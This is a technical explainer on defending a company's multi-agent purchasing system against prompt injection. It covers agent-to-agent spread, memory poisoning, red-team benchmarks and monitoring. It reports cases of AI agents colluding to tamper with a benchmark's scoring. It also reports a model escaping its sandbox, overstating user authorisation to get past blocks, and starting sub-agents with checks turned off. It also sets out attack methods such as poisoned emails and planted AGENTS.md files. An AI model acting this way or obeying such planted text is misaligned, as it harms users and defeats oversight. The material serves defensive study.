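An injected instruction can tell an agent to pass the same instruction to other agents. If each affected agent contacts four others and succeeds with 20% of them, it affects 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 new agents on average. Each round is then smaller than the last, and one affected agent leads to about five in total, including itself. If each affected agent contacts six others instead, it affects 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 new agents on average. Each round is then larger than the last, and the tenth adds about 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6 affected agents.

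Spread tends to grow when agents have more than 1/p contacts, where p is the chance of success with each. This assumes that every contact is with an agent the text has not yet reached. The purchasing company's few agents would soon run out of new contacts, so the threshold matters most in large or open networks.

Lee and Tiwari demonstrated the mechanism in "Prompt Infection" (2024), in which a compromised agent copied a malicious prompt and passed it to connected agents, according to *LLM agents security duality* (2026). *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) notes that such early work relied on hand-made attacks in specific applications. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in one set-up of Morris II, another early experiment, about one in five generated messages compromised a new email assistant. The 20% in the example is therefore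 plausible for some systems but not a general estimate.

More recent experiments show large differences between models. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (*Mind Viruses*, 2026) gave one of six programming agents an idea and instructions to spread it. The ideas ranged from a love of whales to the dominance of AI over people, and an automated search had refined their wording to help them spread. The idea of AI dominance took hold among Gemini 3 Flash agents but not among Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 agents. Ideas also spread much less when the first agent could reach the others only through an intermediary.

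In a second experiment, agents met in pairs and passed instructions along a chain. Some instructions required an action, such as running an unknown installation script. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted completely, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so a stronger model is not always safer. Agents with work to do were less likely to pass the instructions on, mostly because the work distracted them.

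A short warning about self-spreading ideas stopped almost all of the spread, even when the researchers refined the attacks against it. It worked better than the warnings in Tenet's tests, perhaps because instructions to copy a piece of text are easier to recognize than a false error report. The warning takes almost no time, so the purchasing company should include it in each agent's instructions. However, it would do little against an attack that doesn't include instructions to spread something.

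The way agents are connected can also affect how easily a few of them sway the rest. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 10,000 agents that had agreed on a word, then added agents that always used a different one. On the network with the most unevenly distributed connections, the added agents could change the whole population's choice when they held the best-connected positions and made up a median of 3% of the population. They had to make up 16% in random positions and 35% in the least-connected ones. The simulation used the behaviour of older models in a simple word game, so these percentages don't apply to injections. But the results support protecting the best-connected agent first, which in the purchasing system is the orchestrator.

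Agents may coordinate in harmful ways without an outside attacker. Passaro and colleagues cite an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents worked together to tamper with a benchmark's scoring, which led to a successful cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face.

### Why a majority vote gives little protection

The company might ask three agents whether a supplier's new bank account is genuine, then follow the majority. Suppose each agent is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent. The chance that exactly two are wrong is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7%, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1³ = 0.1%. The majority is therefore wrong 2.8% of the time.

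If all three agents fail on the same poisoned source, the figure stays at 10%, so the second and third votes add cost but no protection. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) gives the general formulas as 3p² − 2p³ for independent votes and p for identical ones. An attacker's text that reliably fools one agent may win all three votes.

Models also tend to make the same mistakes when no attacker is involved. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on tasks such as judging whether one sentence followed from another. With k models and an average correlation φ between their errors, the number of effectively independent votes is k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), which in the main test was 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member, and in two further tests the best member beat the panel.

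Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it looks, since unanimous answers in Kohli's main test were right only 90.9% of the time. Choosing better models may not make their errors more independent, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

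A program that counts agents' votes by exact wording may let a misled minority win if the misled agents repeat the same sentence while the honest ones word their answers differently. Grouping answers by meaning avoids this problem, according to *SMSR* (2026), although 37.8% of the attacks in one of its tests still succeeded.

Giving the agents different sources would help more than using different models. To check the bank account, one agent could read the email and another the signed contract, and an employee could call the supplier. A parallel vote takes about as long as the slowest agent, but three agents cost roughly three times as much as one, so the company should save votes for questions where the agents have separate evidence.

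### Starting sub-agents and merging their results

Each sub-agent should get its own sandbox and its own short-lived credentials, with only the authority its part of the task needs. Otherwise, a compromised sub-agent may be able to read another's files or use its tokens, as in Google's Dialogflow. Separate folders are not enough to isolate agents. Programmers often give each agent a Git worktree, a separate working copy of a project, but as a UT Austin lecture points out, all the copies share one database of changes. In an experiment with parallel Claude agents, Anthropic instead gave each agent its own container and its own copy of the project.

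Starting a container and issuing a token usually takes seconds at most, which matters little if the agent then works for several minutes. Combining the agents' results can take longer, because two agents may have changed the same file in incompatible ways. A live accounting system usually can't be copied for each agent, so it still needs reservations and checks when agents write to it.

As with Dana's monthly limit, separate credentials don't cap what the agents spend together. The company therefore needs limits for the whole task, covering total spending, number of sub-agents, outgoing emails and running time. If a sub-agent starts others, they must draw on the same limits. Updating the totals takes little time, but a task that reaches a limit has to wait for a person or stop.

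When the orchestrator combines several reports, the FIDES rule for joining labels applies, so one report based on a stranger's email makes the whole summary untrusted, even if two trusted reports agree with it. Computing the label takes almost no time. In Nandy's system of six agents, signing and filtering the messages added only 225 milliseconds across 15 messages, or 4.7% of the running time.

The orchestrator also needs access to the original sources. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) had five models merge reports from other agents about short fictional stories. When an attacker had misled the reporting agent, the merging models repeated its error in 751 of 757 cases, unsurprisingly, since they had nothing to check the reports against. When given the original text, they made no errors in 780 cases.

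The researchers also planted forged records among the files that Claude Code searched. Claude Opus 5 accepted one set of forgeries in 1 of 180 runs when it read the files itself, but in 75 of 180 when the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 read them and reported back. It never accepted them when a second Opus 5 did the reading. Reading the originals does not always prevent the error. In OpenAI's Codex, GPT-5.6-sol read the files itself and still accepted a forged correction notice in 172 of 180 runs.

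Checking the originals takes time. Opus 5 averaged 6.3 rounds of tool calls when it read the files itself and 3.2 when it delegated, so the purchasing company might reserve this check for results that lead to a payment or a change in a supplier's record. Warning the orchestrator that the files may be unreliable takes less time. In a smaller test by Wang and Mannby, this warning cut the errors from 15 in 40 runs to 1. Making the sub-agent quote the original record worked about as well, leaving 3 errors.

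## Controlling what agents remember between sessions

An orchestrator that accepts a false report may make a bad decision. If it also saves the report, it can repeat that decision weeks later, when the original email is no longer in its context. The same risk applies to the purchasing system's supplier notes and anything else an agent keeps between sessions.

### Where agents keep what they learn

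Most deployed agents learn by saving text and settings, while the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay the same. This helps with security because a company can read and delete a saved note but can't easily find a single lesson in a model's weights. Agents save this material in five kinds of store.

| Store | Example at the purchasing company | Who or what writes it | When the system reads it |
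|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation memory | "This supplier answers fastest by phone" | The agent, during or after a session | At the start of every session, or when a search finds it |
| Retrieved examples | The steps of an earlier filter order | The agent's program, often after a user approves the result | When a new request resembles the old one |
| Saved skills | A procedure for comparing quotes | The agent, an employee or an outside publisher | When a task matches the skill's description |
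| Instruction files | "Get three quotes for orders above $1,000" | Developers, or anything else that can write to the folder | When the agent starts work in that folder |
| Tool configuration | The command that starts the stock server | An administrator, an installer or the agent itself | When the agent's program starts |

Where a memory is stored affects how much harm it can do. In the personal agent OpenClaw, memory is a set of text files that the agent can edit. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenClaw puts a few core files into the context on every run, while the agent sees other notes, such as daily notes, only if it retrieves them. A false statement in a core file therefore reaches every later session, but one in a daily note may never be retrieved.

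Tool configuration is different because ordinary software reads it. A hostile entry takes effect the next time the program starts, before the model has read anything, so the model cannot refuse it.

### Planting, retrieval and action

Memory poisoning means planting false or hostile content in what an agent stores for later sessions. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, writes the memory cycle as two formulas:

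Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Mₜ is the memory after session t, τₜ is everything that happened in that session, and U is the step that writes to memory. When a user makes a request xₜ, the retrieval step ρ selects the memories cₜ to add to the context. A hostile email that the agent reads in session 3 is part of τ₃, so it can enter M₃ and then the context of any later session. The attacker doesn't have to change the memory software or anything the user types.

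The attack has three stages: planting, in which the attacker gets the content into a store; retrieval, in which a later session loads it; and action, in which the agent does something harmful because of it. A failure at any stage stops the attack, but by default little prevents retrieval. *The Price of Safety* (2026) points out that retrieval ranks memories by similarity and never checks whether they are trustworthy. A false note about the filter supplier's bank account is therefore most likely to come up when the agent is about to pay that supplier.

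### From write access to a single email

Early research assumed that the attacker could already add records to an agent's memory. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), for example, studied how to get the agent to retrieve those records. The method searched for a trigger phrase that made any request containing it resemble the planted records more than the genuine ones. Requests without the phrase worked almost as well as before.

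The researchers tested a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a healthcare agent, with fewer than 0.1% of the records poisoned. The paper's abstract gives an average attack success rate above 80%. Its introduction gives a retrieval rate of 82% for the planted records and an end-to-end attack success rate of 63%, which is the better measure of the harm. The result is now mainly of historical interest, because the attack needs both write access and a user whose request contains the trigger.

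*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that requires no write access, only an ordinary account on an agent whose users share one memory. In the paper's medical example, the attacker asks questions that lead the agent to reason that patient A's data is now under patient B. The system saves this reasoning as an example. When someone later asks for A's prescription, the agent retrieves the example, imitates it and looks up B's instead. In the systems studied, a user's feedback helps decide whether to save a record, so attackers can presumably approve their own records.

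MINJA planted its records 98.2% of the time and achieved the attacker's goal 76.8% of the time on shopping, medical and general question-answering agents running GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Giving each user a separate memory would stop the attack unless the attacker took over the victim's account.

By July 2026 an attacker needed only an email address to plant a false memory in an agent. Zhang and colleagues trained a model, MemGhost, to write an email that makes the agent save the memory without telling the user. They trained it on a simulated personal agent they had built, so it needed no feedback from real agents. An attack counted as a success only if the agent saved the memory, showed the user no sign of it and acted on it in a later session.

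The table shows success rates in 56 test cases. In a background run, a scheduler starts the agent and the user may see no message. In a foreground run, the user asks the agent to check the inbox. For the last column, the user also asked the agent to report what it had checked and done.

| Agent and model | Background | Foreground | Foreground, with a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% | 1.8% |
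| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% | 23.2% |
| Hermes, GPT-5.4 | 82.1% | 51.8% | 3.6% |

The test made the action stage easier for the attacker than it would be in practice, because Zhang and colleagues used only the 108 of 200 false memories that changed GPT-5.4's behaviour when inserted by hand. That selection doesn't affect the planting rates, which were also high in background runs, at 96.4% for GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw and 73.2% for Sonnet 4.6. Both models now have successors that the study did not test. But the same two models resisted all five kinds of hand-written attack, so a company can't conclude that an agent is safe because it resists crude attempts.

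Asking for a report does more to reveal the attack than to prevent it. On OpenClaw, the false memory was still saved 67.9% of the time, and the user would have to notice and delete it. Nobody asks for a report in a background run. Having the agent's program list every change to memory would be more reliable, since the program carries out the writes and wouldn't follow injected instructions to leave one out.

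Existing defences against injections did poorly. A detector that inspected each email missed 91.6% of the attacks. A monitor that read the whole run missed 93.5% on OpenClaw and 40.4% on the Claude Code SDK. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) also found that such defences do not cover memory poisoning, and that agents designed to save and retrieve memories more readily are easier to exploit.

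### Attacks through memory files and settings

Researchers at the networking company Cisco found an attack, which they named MemoryTrap, that poisons the memory of Claude Code. It requires much more access than an attack by email, because the user has to ask the agent to set up an untrusted project and approve installing its packages. An installation script then overwrites the memory files of every project on the computer. It also adds a hook, a command that Claude Code runs automatically, in this case before every prompt.

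The version Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of these files into the system prompt, which contains the agent's basic instructions. When the researchers asked the poisoned agent where to keep a secret key, it recommended putting the key in the project's source code and gave no warning. Cisco demonstrated this on one product and did not report a success rate.

Anthropic removed user memories from Claude Code's system prompt in version 2.1.50. It also told Cisco that Claude Code fully trusts the computer's user, including scripts that run as that user, and that users are responsible for vetting the packages they install. Anthropic is right that such a script could steal files without touching the agent's memory, but poisoned memory keeps affecting the agent after the user deletes the package. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026) describes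 how one poisoned entry can also spread to other users and sub-agents.

In October 2026 the firm Forever Security reported a case in which the attacker's text led to a change in tool configuration. The firm's software had stopped a programming agent on a customer's computer from installing a known malicious package. The agent was following an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder. Such files normally contain a developer's instructions for a project. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* says that nobody knew how the file got there. A web page can save such a file without a click, and about half of the firm's customers run a programming agent in their Downloads folder.

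Forever's researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, reproduced the attack on OpenAI's Codex. *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* explains that the file led Codex to register a hostile MCP server in its settings for the whole computer. Every later Codex session would then run the attacker's command, in any project. None of the checks for admitting a tool server would have applied, because the agent added the server itself.

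In *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, Markovic (2026) quotes the researchers: "Codex ran the malware in more than 90% of attempts." Most of those attempts used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once, on an isolated machine. With a different file, they got Claude Code to send its requests and the user's login token to their server about 50% of the time. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) notes that Forever, which published the findings, sells monitoring for agents, so its post is also advertising.

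Forever Security seems to go too far in arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md file in its folder is working as designed. According to Markovic, Codex ignores these files in untrusted folders, but it starts to trust the Downloads folder after someone has used Codex there. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, which found similar problems in three programming agents, recommends attaching trust to the content instead of the folder. If Codex applied this rule to instruction files, a new AGENTS.md in Downloads would need approval before Codex followed it.

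Attackers can also reach these stores in other ways. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a compromised code library that wrote its own AGENTS.md file when it detected Codex. Codex then added a five-minute delay to the user's program and left the change out of its summary. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) showed in *Caught in the Hook* that settings inside an untrusted project could make Claude Code run commands and reveal the user's Anthropic key. Skills carry a similar risk. In February 2026 the researcher Ido Levi found nine hostile skills on the public marketplace ClawdHub, which had been downloaded about 6,880 times in total.

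### Rules for saving and using memories

The purchasing company should first decide who may write to each store. The mail agent can propose a supplier note, but ordinary software should save it, and no agent should be able to edit instruction files or tool configuration. Some facts don't belong in memory. The accounting system already has each supplier's bank details, so the payments agent can look them up each time, which takes one extra call and loses no useful learning.

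The program should save each note with its date, its source and a list of any earlier notes it draws on. As with the record of a request's origin, the program must fill in these fields itself instead of leaving them to the model.

A model that rates how trustworthy each note sounds can give a confident lie a high rating. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) tested such ratings in two experiments. In one, the ratings kept out all the poisoned notes but were so strict that they might also have blocked useful ones. In the other, which used Gemini 2.0 Flash, the ratings did not distinguish confident truths from confident falsehoods.

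*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) gets around this by limiting the score according to the source:

trust = min(source score, content score)

If a stranger's email scores 0.2 for its source and 0.9 for its confident wording, taking the minimum gives it 0.2, and better wording can't raise that score. An average would give it 0.55. The 0.2 limit also applies to anything derived from the email, so the mail agent doesn't make a claim more trusted by summarizing it.

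When an agent saves something it learned from an outsider, the note should record it as data, not as an instruction. For example, the note should read "Northway's email of 3 May says that collections close at 4 pm", not "Book all collections before 4 pm". In a later session, the program should give the note the same label as the original email and keep it away from the model that plans the work, as CaMeL and FIDES do with new data. Without the label, a new session would not be the fresh start that Meta's Rule of Two assumes.

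Each user and project should have a separate store, so that one employee's poisoned session can't affect everyone. But Dana's colleagues then don't benefit from what her agent has learned. The company can also keep a shared store and have a person review each note before it goes in.

New skills and changes to configuration always need review, because they can run code. The program can store a hash of the approved version and refuse to load anything that doesn't match, as it does with tool definitions. Such changes should be rare enough for a person to read each one.

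An agent's notes should expire. A note about a supplier's holiday hours might last two weeks and one about its usual delivery time six months, after which the agent has to check again. Expiry limits how long a false note can do harm, but it doesn't stop an attacker who profits within days.

Finally, the company should keep a log of every memory change and a daily copy of each memory store, somewhere the agents can't write to. MemoryTrap overwrote every project's memory file, so a backup on the same computer might not have survived.

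### Recovering from a false bank account

Suppose the company recorded the source of each memory and kept daily copies, but had not yet banned bank details from memory or required a trusted source for each payee. On day 3, the system reads an email that gives a false account number for the filter supplier. On day 10, the real supplier calls about an unpaid invoice.

The company first stops payments and memory writes, and moves the email out of the agents' reach. Otherwise, an agent could read the email again and save the same note after the clean-up. Staff then use the recorded sources to trace what came from the email.

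| Day | What the system did | Based on | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Saved a note with the false account | The email | Delete the note |
| 4 | Changed the supplier's record | The note | Restore the old account number |
| 5 | Paid $1,800 for 40 filters | The record | Ask the bank to recall the payment |
| 6 | Saved a summary of the supplier's terms | The note and two genuine emails | Rebuild it from the genuine emails |
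| 7 | Saved a skill for repeat orders | The summary | Rewrite it so that it looks up the account |
| 9 | Paid $900 for 20 filters | The skill | Ask the bank to recall the payment |

The two payments total $2,700. Cleaning the agents' memory won't recover that money or correct the supplier's record, so the company needs to do both, whichever cleaning method it chooses.

Suppose the system saved 60 memories between day 3 and day 10, including the note, the summary and the skill. A full rollback restores the copy from the end of day 2. It removes all three bad memories even if nobody has traced them, but it also removes the other 57. The rollback works only if the company chooses the right date, because a copy from day 4 would bring the false note back.

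Selective deletion removes or repairs the three bad memories and keeps the other 57. But it depends on two recorded links, from the note to the summary and from the summary to the skill. If the program records each link correctly 95% of the time, it records both correctly about 90% of the time (0.95²). In the other 10% of cases, staff who relied on the log alone would leave at least the skill in place, and the next repeat order would pay the attacker again.

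Searching every store for the false account number would catch most of these leftovers. It would miss a memory that doesn't contain the number, such as a note that this supplier's bank details need no further checks.

The company can also combine the two methods by restoring the day 2 copy and then putting back the memories it can account for. Suppose 40 of the 57 came only from employees and the company's own records, with no link to the false note. The program can put these back automatically, and a person can review the 17 based on outside material in 34 minutes, at two minutes each. This is probably the best choice when the company doubts its log, while selective deletion is enough when the log is complete and the search finds nothing more.

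Skills and configuration need a full rollback because one missed change can run code, and there are usually few good changes to lose. In a case like Forever's, deleting the planted file would leave the hostile server in the agent's settings. *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* advises removing the changed settings by hand and replacing the user's tokens, since a stolen token still works.

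The company can use the same comparison of losses to decide what its agents may save. An agent that forgets a supplier has stopped making a filter wastes a few searches, but one that remembers a false payment account can lose $1,800 on a single order. The company can therefore let agents save ordinary notes from outsiders fairly freely, provided that nothing in those notes can set a payee, change a permission or start a program.

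## Testing the whole system, watching it and stopping it

A company that checks its tokens, hashes and labels one at a time can still miss an attack path that avoids them all. The false bank account went through an email, a note and a supplier record before any money moved, and each step looked normal. A useful test has to start where an attacker would, with an email or a courier's reply, and end by checking what happened to the money and the data.

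### A test plan for complete paths

The purchasing company's inventory lists 12 paths from an untrusted input to a leak or a wrong change. From each path, the testers identify a goal an attacker might have, such as sending the filter contract's prices to a rival. They then place hostile content at every point where text from outsiders can enter the system.

| Entry point | Hostile content | Harm to look for |
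|---|---|---|
| Incoming mail | A quote with a hidden instruction, or a believable notice of new bank details | A payment to the wrong account, or contract prices in outgoing mail |
| Courier agent's replies | A demand for a deposit, or a series of friendly questions | A payment, or company data in the orchestrator's answers |
| Tool descriptions and agent cards | An instruction about some other tool | A changed recipient or payee |
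| Supplier notes | A false note saved a week earlier | A wrong payment in a session that reads no email |
| Records and error messages | A false stock figure, or a fake repair instruction | Needless orders, or an unexpected command |

The tests run in a copy of the system with the same model version, standing instructions, agent software and approval settings. The copy's access tokens have the same limits as the real ones but work only on a dummy bank, inbox and accounting system. If the testers gave the agents weaker permissions, some attacks would fail for reasons that don't apply to the real system. The copy also needs strong isolation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.1, reports that during outside testing Mythos 5.1 used a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside the sandbox.

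The copy should look like the real system too, because models increasingly notice tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the blogger cheema examines Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, which look for misbehavior in general. In 43% of the transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how this awareness changes the model's behavior, so a company can't simply correct its own test results for it. Realistic supplier names, old email threads and ordinary spelling mistakes should at least make the test less obvious.

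For every run, the testers record whether harm occurred and whether the agents completed or refused the task. They should measure harm from the dummy bank's ledger, the outbox, the records and the memory files, since a hijacked agent may report that all went well. A system can also score low on harm and still be useless. In tests by Mao and colleagues, the model Minimax-M3 had almost the same final harm score in the agent programs OpenCode and OpenClaw, but its score for lost usefulness was 14.8 in OpenCode and 51.1 in OpenClaw. The company therefore has to test the agent program it will use, and run ordinary requests without any attack for comparison.

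Ten attack texts for each of the 12 paths, with five runs of each because the agents' behavior varies, make 600 runs.

The company can also learn a lot from a much cheaper test, in which a short script that always obeys the attacker replaces the orchestrator's model. The test checks whether the payee rule, the $1,800 limit and the other controls stop the harm. If the script pays a stranger, the company was relying on the model alone to refuse such payments, and the next update could change how the model behaves. Updates come often. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November, ten weeks after the system card for version 5.1.

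### What the benchmarks measure

Public benchmarks can supply attack ideas, but each covers only part of the plan. AgentDojo contains 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals, and it tests whether a single agent obeys text its tools return. TAMAS, by Kavathekar and colleagues, tests teams of agents, and some of its attacks come from hostile or colluding team members. A2ASecBench focuses on weaknesses in how agents find one another and exchange tasks over A2A.

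| Benchmark | Where the attack starts | What it scores | What the purchasing company would still have to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Text returned by a tool | Attacker's goal reached, user's task completed | Handoffs, the courier agent, memory |
| TAMAS | Prompts, tool results or a hostile agent in the team | Safety together with usefulness | Its own tokens and limits, other companies' agents |
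| A2ASecBench | The A2A exchange itself | Safety together with usefulness | MCP tools, paths that cross both protocols |

Tests even differ in what they count as a successful attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a contest in which people attacked ten models and five defences using AgentDojo's tasks. A contestant's attack counted only if the agent completed both the attacker's task and the user's, whereas the study's automated attacks counted as long as the agent completed the attacker's. A user would probably not notice an attack that meets the stricter rule. The purchasing company should also count attacks that meet only the looser rule, because it loses the $1,800 whether or not the filters arrive.

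### Red teaming with attackers who adapt

Real attackers change their wording after each failure, so red teaming, in which people or programs act as the attacker, imitates them more closely than a benchmark with fixed attack texts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public contest run by the testing firm Gray Swan. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

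Gray Swan published 95 of the successful attacks. All 95 succeeded against Qwen and none worked on any closed model, so a company that tests Claude or GPT with them will probably get a perfect score that means very little. Gray Swan shares the attacks on each closed model with that model's developer and gives the full set to the British and American government AI institutes.

The contests have continued, with rounds in April, June, July and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on production agent software, which is closer to what companies run than a model in a test environment.

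Anthropic uses the contests' results to compare models. For the Fable 5.1 system card, Gray Swan chose 1,804 attacks that had worked against several models and ran them in 37 scenarios. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
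| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the Claude models without Anthropic's special protections against injection, while the other models may have had some, so the comparison doesn't obviously favour Claude in that respect. Anthropic does leave out models that contestants had attacked directly, because the attacks fit those models too well.

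Fable 5.1's average doesn't show how results varied by kind of work. After 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 4.1% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% with ordinary tools. The coding figure partly reflects the older Opus 4.8, because a safety filter passed the request to that model in about half of the coding runs.

New attacks can also make an unchanged model look worse. Opus 5's attack success rate after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark was 2.0% at its release, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, but 4.8% in the later Fable 5.1 system card. By then Anthropic was reporting on nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, which probably explain most of the rise, although Gray Swan had also begun to include the switch to older models. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give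 false confidence. It also runs tests in which an automated attacker keeps refining its texts for the scenarios. Those tests may overstate the risk, because a real attacker usually can't see the target system or try as often without someone noticing.

Later releases have kept improving, but their developers' claims are harder to compare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes. However, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from its own user less often than the other models in the comparison, so resistance to injections doesn't protect a company from a dishonest employee. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to injections than GPT-5.6 Sol. VentureBeat compared earlier models from four developers and found that the developers used different tests,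 which makes it hard to rank their models against each other. A company choosing between two models should run its own 600 tests on both.

### What a result of zero proves

Peters-Gill and colleagues recorded no successful attacks in 949 trials of multi-CaMeL with each model. If the true success rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no successes in 949 independent trials would be 0.999⁹⁴⁹, or about 39%, so the result hardly counts against a rate of 0.1%. At a true rate of 0.4%, the chance falls to about 2%. Their method, the Wilson interval, gives a simple upper limit at 95% confidence when there are no successes in n trials:

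upper limit = 3.84 / (n + 3.84)

For 949 trials, this is 3.84 / 952.84 ≈ 0.4%. The same formula shows how little some other perfect scores establish.

| Test | Successful attacks | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-CaMeL, each model | 0 of 949 | 0.4% |
| Trajectory Labs' test of Claude Code, three models together | 0 of 720 | 0.5% |
| Opus 5 in a web browser | 0 of 129 scenarios | 2.9% |
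| OMNI-LEAK against CaMeL | 0 of 5 | 43% |

If all 600 of the purchasing company's tests ended without harm, the upper limit on the rate of harm would be about 0.6%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,840 tests, all ending without harm.

These limits assume that the trials are independent, which they often aren't. The 949 trials combine 97 tasks with 35 attacker goals. In the extreme case, where each goal either always works against a system or never does, the test contains just 35 separate results, and the upper limit rises to almost 10%. A company therefore learns more from adding new goals and new wording than from repeating old attacks.

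A small rate also grows with use. If an agent reads 50 hostile emails and each has a 1% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.01)⁵⁰ ≈ 39.5%

At 0.4% per email, it is still about 18%.

Here too, attempts are not always independent. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 as it operated a computer through its screen, without extra safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 78.6% after about eight. Attacks probably succeeded quickly against some targets and failed all 200 times against others. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

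The 0.4% and 39.5% figures therefore don't predict how often real attacks will succeed. An attacker who finds a wording that works will send it again, which raises the real rate above the tested one, while an attacker whose clumsy first emails raise an alarm may be stopped before a fiftieth try. The figures are best used to compare two versions of a system and to decide how much harm a single success should be able to do. For example, a company that can't rule out one success in 250 attempts should make sure that a success costs it $1,800 rather than $50,000.

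### Tracing each action to its cause

Some attacks will get through the tests, so the company also has to watch the live system. Evidence of an attack usually exists, but it is scattered across separate logs. *AI Agents Are Talking, Are You Listening?* (Shapira, 2026) points out that each platform may log its own calls while no log shows the whole chain or everything the agents shared. Shapira's company, Reco, sells security software and may benefit from this warning, but the purchasing company does have this problem. Its mail server recorded an email, its database an edit and its bank a payment.

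The usual remedy is a trace identifier, a number that the program creates when Dana makes her request and attaches to every later call and handoff. Each entry also names the user, the agent, the source that influenced the action and the authority the agent used. For the bank-details fraud, the log might look like this:

| Time | Trace and user | Agent and action | Source | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
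| 10:02:10 | 2041, Dana | Mail agent reads an email | Outside sender | Permission to read mail |
| 10:02:40 | 2041, Dana | Records agent changes a supplier's account number | The email | Permission to update records |
| 10:03:20 | 2041, Dana | Payments agent schedules $1,800 | The changed record | Ten-minute token for $1,800 |

No single log line would alarm anyone, but a rule can flag the sequence in which outside text changes a payee and a payment then goes to that payee. Other useful rules might flag an agent that writes to a new address after reading a contract, or changes tool configuration after reading a web page.

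The sequence may take several days. If the agent saves the false account on Monday and pays on Wednesday, the two actions have different trace numbers. The saved note and the supplier record should therefore keep the number of the trace that last changed them, so Wednesday's payment can be traced back to Monday's email. The trail still ends at Northway, which keeps its own logs. The company can send its trace number with a request, and the contract can require Northway to store the number and answer questions about it.

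Ordinary software has to write these entries, as it does the signed record of a request's origin, because an agent's own account of its authority may be wrong even when nobody is attacking. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found rare cases where the model got around a block, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. In very rare cases, it started sub-agents with their permission checks turned off. Such behavior appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs and seemed aimed at finishing the user's task. Even so, any new sub-agent with fewer checks than its parent should trigger an alert.

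### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

Rules catch only the sequences that someone anticipated. In September 2026 Google introduced a service, still in private preview, that looks for unusual behavior in general. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers. Fast statistical models scan all sessions and flag the unusual ones. A slower analysis then evaluates those sessions and explains the result in plain language. The last layer examines individual tool calls and their values. The service reads logs and traces in OpenTelemetry, a widely used open format. Its detection categories include tool misuse, abuse of privileges, cascading failures and agents that abandon their role.

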